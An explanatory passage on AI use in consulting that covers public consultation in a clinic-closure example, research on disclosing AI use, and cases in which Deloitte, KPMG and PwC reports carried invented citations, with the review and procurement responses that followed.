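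When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients and gave them points by rank. With ten recipients, for example, the top one might get nine points and the last none. The system added up the points and showed the charity's staff the recipients with the most. Participants generally thought the resulting process was fairer, and the charity became aware of inconsistencies in its own decisions.

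This still requires value judgements, since somebody must decide how much each group's vote counts. The researchers asked the participants about this too, and the participants gave the charity's staff the most weight. The method is also better suited to a charity that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision than to an authority that will close one clinic. But the authority could borrow part of it by having patients, staff and board members each set the weights in the agent's scoring table. The consultant could then show the board which closure each group's weights lead to.

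Public involvement can also change an established rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how patients and others objected that the US system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to older people and some demographic groups. After 20 years and many rounds of consultation, the authorities adopted a rule with ten factors, which doctors and patient groups praised.

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed published AI projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects asked people for their preferences or comments but seldom let them decide what to build or whether to build it. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation as a form of tokenism when those in power remain free to ignore the answers.

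English courts have recognised a version of this problem. Since a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, public bodies that consult have had to do so while their proposals are still at a formative stage. In 2014 the Supreme Court found a consultation by Haringey council unlawful, partly because the council had not told residents about other ways to absorb a funding cut. A survey that asks patients only which of three clinics to close might face a similar challenge if the authority could instead have kept all three open on fewer days.

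AI could make late consultation more common. An agent can produce a complete sixty-page report before anyone has spoken to a patient, and the board may then treat every objection as a request to reopen finished work. AI could also make late consultation less common, because an agent can analyse a patient's proposed alternative overnight. The outcome depends on whether the firm schedules conversations with patients before or after the recommendation.

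### Telling the client about the AI

People may also object to how the consultant produced the advice. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments covered work from communications to data analysis and art, and people in roles such as supervisor and professor. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, which occurred whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a belief that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work.

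University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* suggests that being found out using AI reduces trust even more than disclosing it. A firm that cares only about its reputation would therefore weigh the trust it would lose by disclosing against the chance of exposure. If disclosure reduces trust by 10 units and exposure by 25, a silent firm loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. A firm that expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to stay silent, and may win work from an honest competitor. Requiring every firm to disclose would remove that advantage, though not the loss of trust.

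These experiments are only a rough guide to consulting. A board that has worked with a consultant for months can judge her by her visits and answers as well as her tools, which might soften the effect. But the board is also paying her, which might make the effect worse.

A loss of trust is not necessarily bad either. A board that trusts the report less may read it more carefully and notice the mistake about the bus. The strongest reason for candour is that the client needs to know what to check, even if candour makes the client somewhat less confident in the firm. The consultant could tell the board which tables the agent produced, which figures she traced to their sources, which clinics she visited and who set the weights. A general statement that "AI assisted this report" would reduce trust without telling the board any of this.

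Trust may depend on what people think they have agreed to. Participants in the main Habermas Machine experiments often endorsed the statements even though they knew an algorithm had written them. However, they could criticise each draft, and nobody presented the text as their own work. In a pilot by the innovation charity Nesta and the Incubator for AI, 144 members of the public discussed Consult and mostly supported it, partly because of its human oversight. Their support might not extend to a consultation in which officials no longer check each response.

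### When to hear people in the clinic case

A consultant who first considers the patients when she reviews the finished draft can notice that it ignores them, but she can't supply what they would have said. She may know about the empty doctor's post because she visited, yet not know that a carer can manage the present journey only between two school runs. She also can't agree to a longer journey on the patients' behalf, or give them a fair hearing after the board has settled on an answer. The authority and the consultancy would have to hear people earlier, while each could still change something:

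| Point in the project | Whom to hear | What they could change | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the brief is final | Board, patients and clinic staff | The question and the options | Search complaints and minutes for people and problems to ask about |
| After the agent assembles the data | Receptionists, nurses, patients, bus operator | Wrong or missing facts | List unusual figures for people to explain |
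| Before anyone sets the weights | Patients from all three clinics, staff, then the board | Trade-offs, such as the longest acceptable journey | Show which weights change the result |
| When a draft is ready | Those who would lose most, and the board | Errors, weak reasons and help with the move | Match each objection to the draft's answer |

Interviews with a few well-placed people may be enough to correct the data. A panel on the trade-offs should include patients who don't use the internet and those who rely on the interpreter at the smallest clinic, since an open invitation would probably miss them. Staff should take part too, but the board should know when staff members' jobs depend on the result. The board makes the decision, and should tell the panel beforehand how far it is prepared to follow the panel's view.

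At the end, the consultant could check whether the report changed in response to each important objection and, if not, whether it gives a reason she could repeat to the person who raised it. An AI could find objections the draft had not answered, but she or the board would have to judge whether an answer was good enough.

Early engagement also has drawbacks. Camden budgeted £31,500 to run its trial, excluding staff time, and a small consultancy project may not have that much to spare. News that a clinic might close could lead staff to find other jobs and patients to register elsewhere. The authority could reduce that risk by asking about all three clinics before it names one.

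## Cases in which consultancies' review failed

Between 2024 and 2026, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC, three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, issued reports containing sources or claims that outsiders challenged as false. Invented sources are among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer only has to look for the book or article. These cases therefore mostly show whether anyone checked the reports, and show little about how well reviewers handle difficult judgements.

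### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the department uses to penalise benefit claimants who miss required activities. Deloitte was to compare the software with the law and policy behind it, for a fee of about A$440,000. It delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a final report on 4 July.

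The errors came to light because an academic took them to the Australian Financial Review, which questioned Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August. According to emails and letters in the department's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist and an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and it gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. Five days after its first questions, the newspaper asked about a quotation from the judge in Amato, a leading case on Australia's unlawful "robo-debt" scheme. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

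In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that AI had produced the faulty citations. The client had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the software's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. But at the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, for what the firm called publishing tasks. They used them to shorten an existing summary of Amato, and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. Deloitte had trained the whole team to compare AI output with the source material, but its review caught only some of the errors.

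By this account, the staff gave the AI only clerical jobs, whereas some of the BCG consultants gave it the whole task. That may be why the review was not thorough enough. But a language model asked to format and complete a citation may fill the gaps with plausible but false details. Two of the report's links also ended in a string of site names and plus signs, similar to the source labels ChatGPT adds after searching the web. Some sources may therefore have come from such a search rather than from Deloitte's own list, though the formatting step could also have left these traces.

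The client nearly caught the invented books and articles three days before the final report was due, when an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included nine broken links. But those links appear to have belonged to real documents. The invented works had no links, so clicking every link would not have exposed them.

After the newspaper asked questions, department staff went through about 140 footnote entries in the final report and marked roughly a third for review. Many had only small faults, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author. For about 20 entries, some of them repeats, staff could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. At ten minutes per entry, checking all 140 would take about 23 hours. If a consultant's time costs A$300 an hour, the check would cost A$7,000, or 1.6% of the fee, which is too little to justify skipping it.

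On 22 August, Deloitte told its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, but by 26 September it had also corrected the summary of Amato in the body of the report. It had meanwhile told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR objected that nobody had told it AI had caused them, according to letters in a second file, the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). It added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back, which Deloitte repaid.

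Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review, and the firm issued corrected documents. The new version disclosed the code-analysis tool that the client had approved. Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions no disclosure of the tools that had produced the errors. In October Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026, so the second review had not fixed everything, even under public scrutiny.

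*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, and that the department's head believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. A partner in charge of a project can normally order a citation check, so this is not an obvious case of a "moral crumple zone". But Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, argued that removing one person would not change the firm's culture.

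### Deloitte's health workforce report in Canada

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors, paid Deloitte just under C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan. The plan, released in May 2025, covered virtual care, incentives to keep staff and the effects of the pandemic. In November, a local news outlet, the Independent, reported that the plan cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done.

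Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Deloitte's report, for example, credited a non-existent paper to Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, and six others. She had worked with only three of them. Asking any of the seven would have exposed the error.

Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It denied using AI to write the report, but said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of research citations. It did not explicitly say that AI had invented the false ones, or explain who had checked them.

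### KPMG and PwC

The KPMG and PwC reports were marketing meant to show expertise, and no client had commissioned them. In October 2025 KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, about organisations that use AI agents. It withdrew the report in June 2026. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

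The claim that AI caused these errors comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text. GPTZero had examined the report's 45 citations, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026). KPMG said it was investigating. The falsehoods are better established than their cause. The organisations know how they use AI and can tell when a description of it is false, but a careless human researcher could also have misdescribed them.

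In August 2026 GPTZero alleged that at least four reports PwC Middle East had published since 2024 contained invented citations, fabricated claims and garbled drafting. PwC replied that it had quality-control processes that it expected everyone to follow, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. PwC did not say in that reply whether staff had used AI or why the processes had failed to stop the errors.

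GPTZero gains publicity for its product when it finds faulty references in a famous firm's work, so it has an interest in blaming AI. Its evidence is still useful because anyone can check whether a cited article exists, though it is harder to tell whether AI invented a missing one. GPTZero does not count every faulty reference as an AI invention, since some may be real works cited badly. The Australian footnotes contained many mistakes that a tired person could have made, such as giving an ombudsman's report the wrong number.

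| Report | Evidence that AI was involved | Who exposed the errors | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Deloitte confirmed that AI caused them | An academic and a newspaper | Comparing AI-completed citations and a case summary with the originals |
| Deloitte, Canada | Deloitte confirmed using AI for some citations | A local news outlet | Confirming that the cited studies existed |
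| KPMG | GPTZero's inference | GPTZero, a newspaper and the organisations described | Checking claims with the organisations or their own publications |
| PwC Middle East | GPTZero's inference | GPTZero | Opening the cited sources, if GPTZero is right |

The last column is partly inference for every report except the Australian one, because the firms have not published a full account of their reviews. Someone may have noticed a problem and been overruled, or the firm may never have assigned anyone to check.

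### Whether the errors reached the recommendations

Deloitte argued in both countries that its errors did not affect its recommendations. This is plausible for much of the Australian report. Citing a nonexistent book about administrative justice does not change whether a piece of software complies with the law. Deloitte also drew on interviews and internal documents, which the citation errors did not affect.

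The argument is weaker where the sources were part of the method. The original version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance June 2025* (2025) lists a review of academic literature among its methods and cites one of the non-existent books in support of that review. In Canada, according to the Independent, Deloitte used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. A recommendation might still hold without those papers, but to show this Deloitte would have to redo the analysis, not just correct the citations.

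Deloitte cited Carney's article in direct support of its recommendation to build the compliance system from flexible, separate modules, but the newspaper pointed out that the article argues against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a modular system would leave room for human assessment of complex cases. That is a reasonable argument for modules, but it doesn't show that Carney's article supports them.

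Deloitte's replacement sources raise further doubt about whether its team had read real sources before writing. It had cited one of the non-existent books attributed to Crawford in six places, with various page numbers, and it replaced all six citations with the same chapter that she co-wrote. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If AI had merely garbled the title of a source that the team had read, the replacement should have been on the same subject. The new Adams citation looks more like a source that someone found for a sentence already written.

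An invented citation may mark a point where evidence was missing. A federal judge found that the US health department's teen pregnancy policy rested on citations that do not exist. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that these citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and there was none. This won't be true of every false citation, but a reviewer who finds one should check what else supports the sentence before looking for a replacement.

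The Australian report is still disputed. In the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), an academic argues that nobody can trust its recommendations, while the department defends its substance. Deloitte called the second review independent, but the review was Deloitte's own, so it could not settle the dispute for a sceptic. To do that, an outside expert would have to trace each recommendation back to its evidence and remove whatever was false.

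### The same failure in court filings

Lawyers have made the same mistake far more often, at least on the public record. By October 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed nearly 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-invented material. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total does not measure how often lawyers fail to check AI output.

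In June 2025 England's High Court considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, and that this duty also applies when they rely on someone else's research. A consulting partner who signs a report that a junior colleague wrote with AI is in much the same position, though no court enforces the duty.

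Opposing lawyers and judges also check court filings much more closely than clients check consultancies' reports. The opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation, and the judge may look up the cases before ruling. A consultancy's client has usually paid for the report and wants to use it, so it has less reason to look for faults. Better detection may therefore partly explain why more failures are known from courts than from consultancies.

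### What clients and firms changed

The Australian government responded mainly through its contracts and purchasing rules. Its AI plan for the public service proposes clauses that would keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, and require them to be transparent about using it (Oberon Review, *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*). The government also has model clauses that require suppliers to get consent for any use of AI in providing a service, even for background research, and to check the accuracy of its outputs. The law firm Mallesons warns in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that approving each use separately could delay a large project.

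A consent clause would have helped in the Deloitte case if staff had obeyed it. The department would have learned that Deloitte had used AI on the citations, and could have checked them before publication. But Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about AI and had trained its staff to check outputs. The clause on responsibility would have helped even less, since Deloitte never argued that using AI excused the errors.

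Other measures are broader. Since November 2025, Australian agencies have had to consider a supplier's ethical conduct when they buy services, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). The government has also consulted on a register of suppliers confirmed to have seriously underperformed. As drafted, it would cover digital contracts that are strategically significant or worth more than A$4 million, so a project of Deloitte's size might not be covered.

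The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year to ask about its work. It also asked Deloitte how it knew there were no similar undetected errors elsewhere. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), in December 2025 the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers and still investigating a possible breach of the suppliers' code of conduct. In a briefing in early 2026, the department said that three official reports on large consultancy contracts recorded no breaches. But those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they could not have included this one.

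The firms have been less specific about what they changed. In its apology, Deloitte referred to "appropriate actions" under its internal policies, and PwC pointed to its existing processes. Neither described a new check on citations. A log of who opened each source and which passage supports the claim would be a useful check, because a client could inspect it.

Clients could also check a sample of the references themselves. If 20 of 140 references cannot be traced, as in the Australian report, looking up ten at random gives about an 80% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes each, that would take less than two hours. One untraceable source would be reason enough to send the report back for a full check.

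### Why these cases give no failure rate

Outsiders found these errors because the reports were public and made claims that anyone could look up. Most consulting reports stay with the client. Deloitte won 349 Australian federal contracts in the 2024–25 financial year, 94 of them classed as consultancies, according to the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable check of the others, so one bad report can't establish a failure rate. The true rate could be much higher than one in 94 or one in 349, or this report could be unusually bad. Journalists and detection companies also choose which firms to investigate, and they have reason to prefer famous ones, which make better stories.

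Even in the Australian report, outsiders could check only some of the work. AI also helped analyse the software's code, which matters more to the findings than the footnotes do. Deloitte says it reviewed that output too, and no public evidence shows that the analysis was wrong. An academic could use a library catalogue to discover that a cited book didn't exist, but checking the code analysis would require access to the government's system.

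Checking footnotes is even less likely to expose advice that doesn't fit the client's situation. If the clinic report overlooked the vacant doctor's post, a journalist could check every footnote and find nothing wrong. A receptionist at the clinic might spot the mistake at once, much as UBS and the NHS recognised that KPMG had misdescribed them.

Invented sources may also become rarer as AI improves. In the Australian case, MyAssist used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and an AI agent that opens its sources has less need to guess their titles. Reports would then be more accurate, but outsiders would lose one of the few signs that nobody checked a report.
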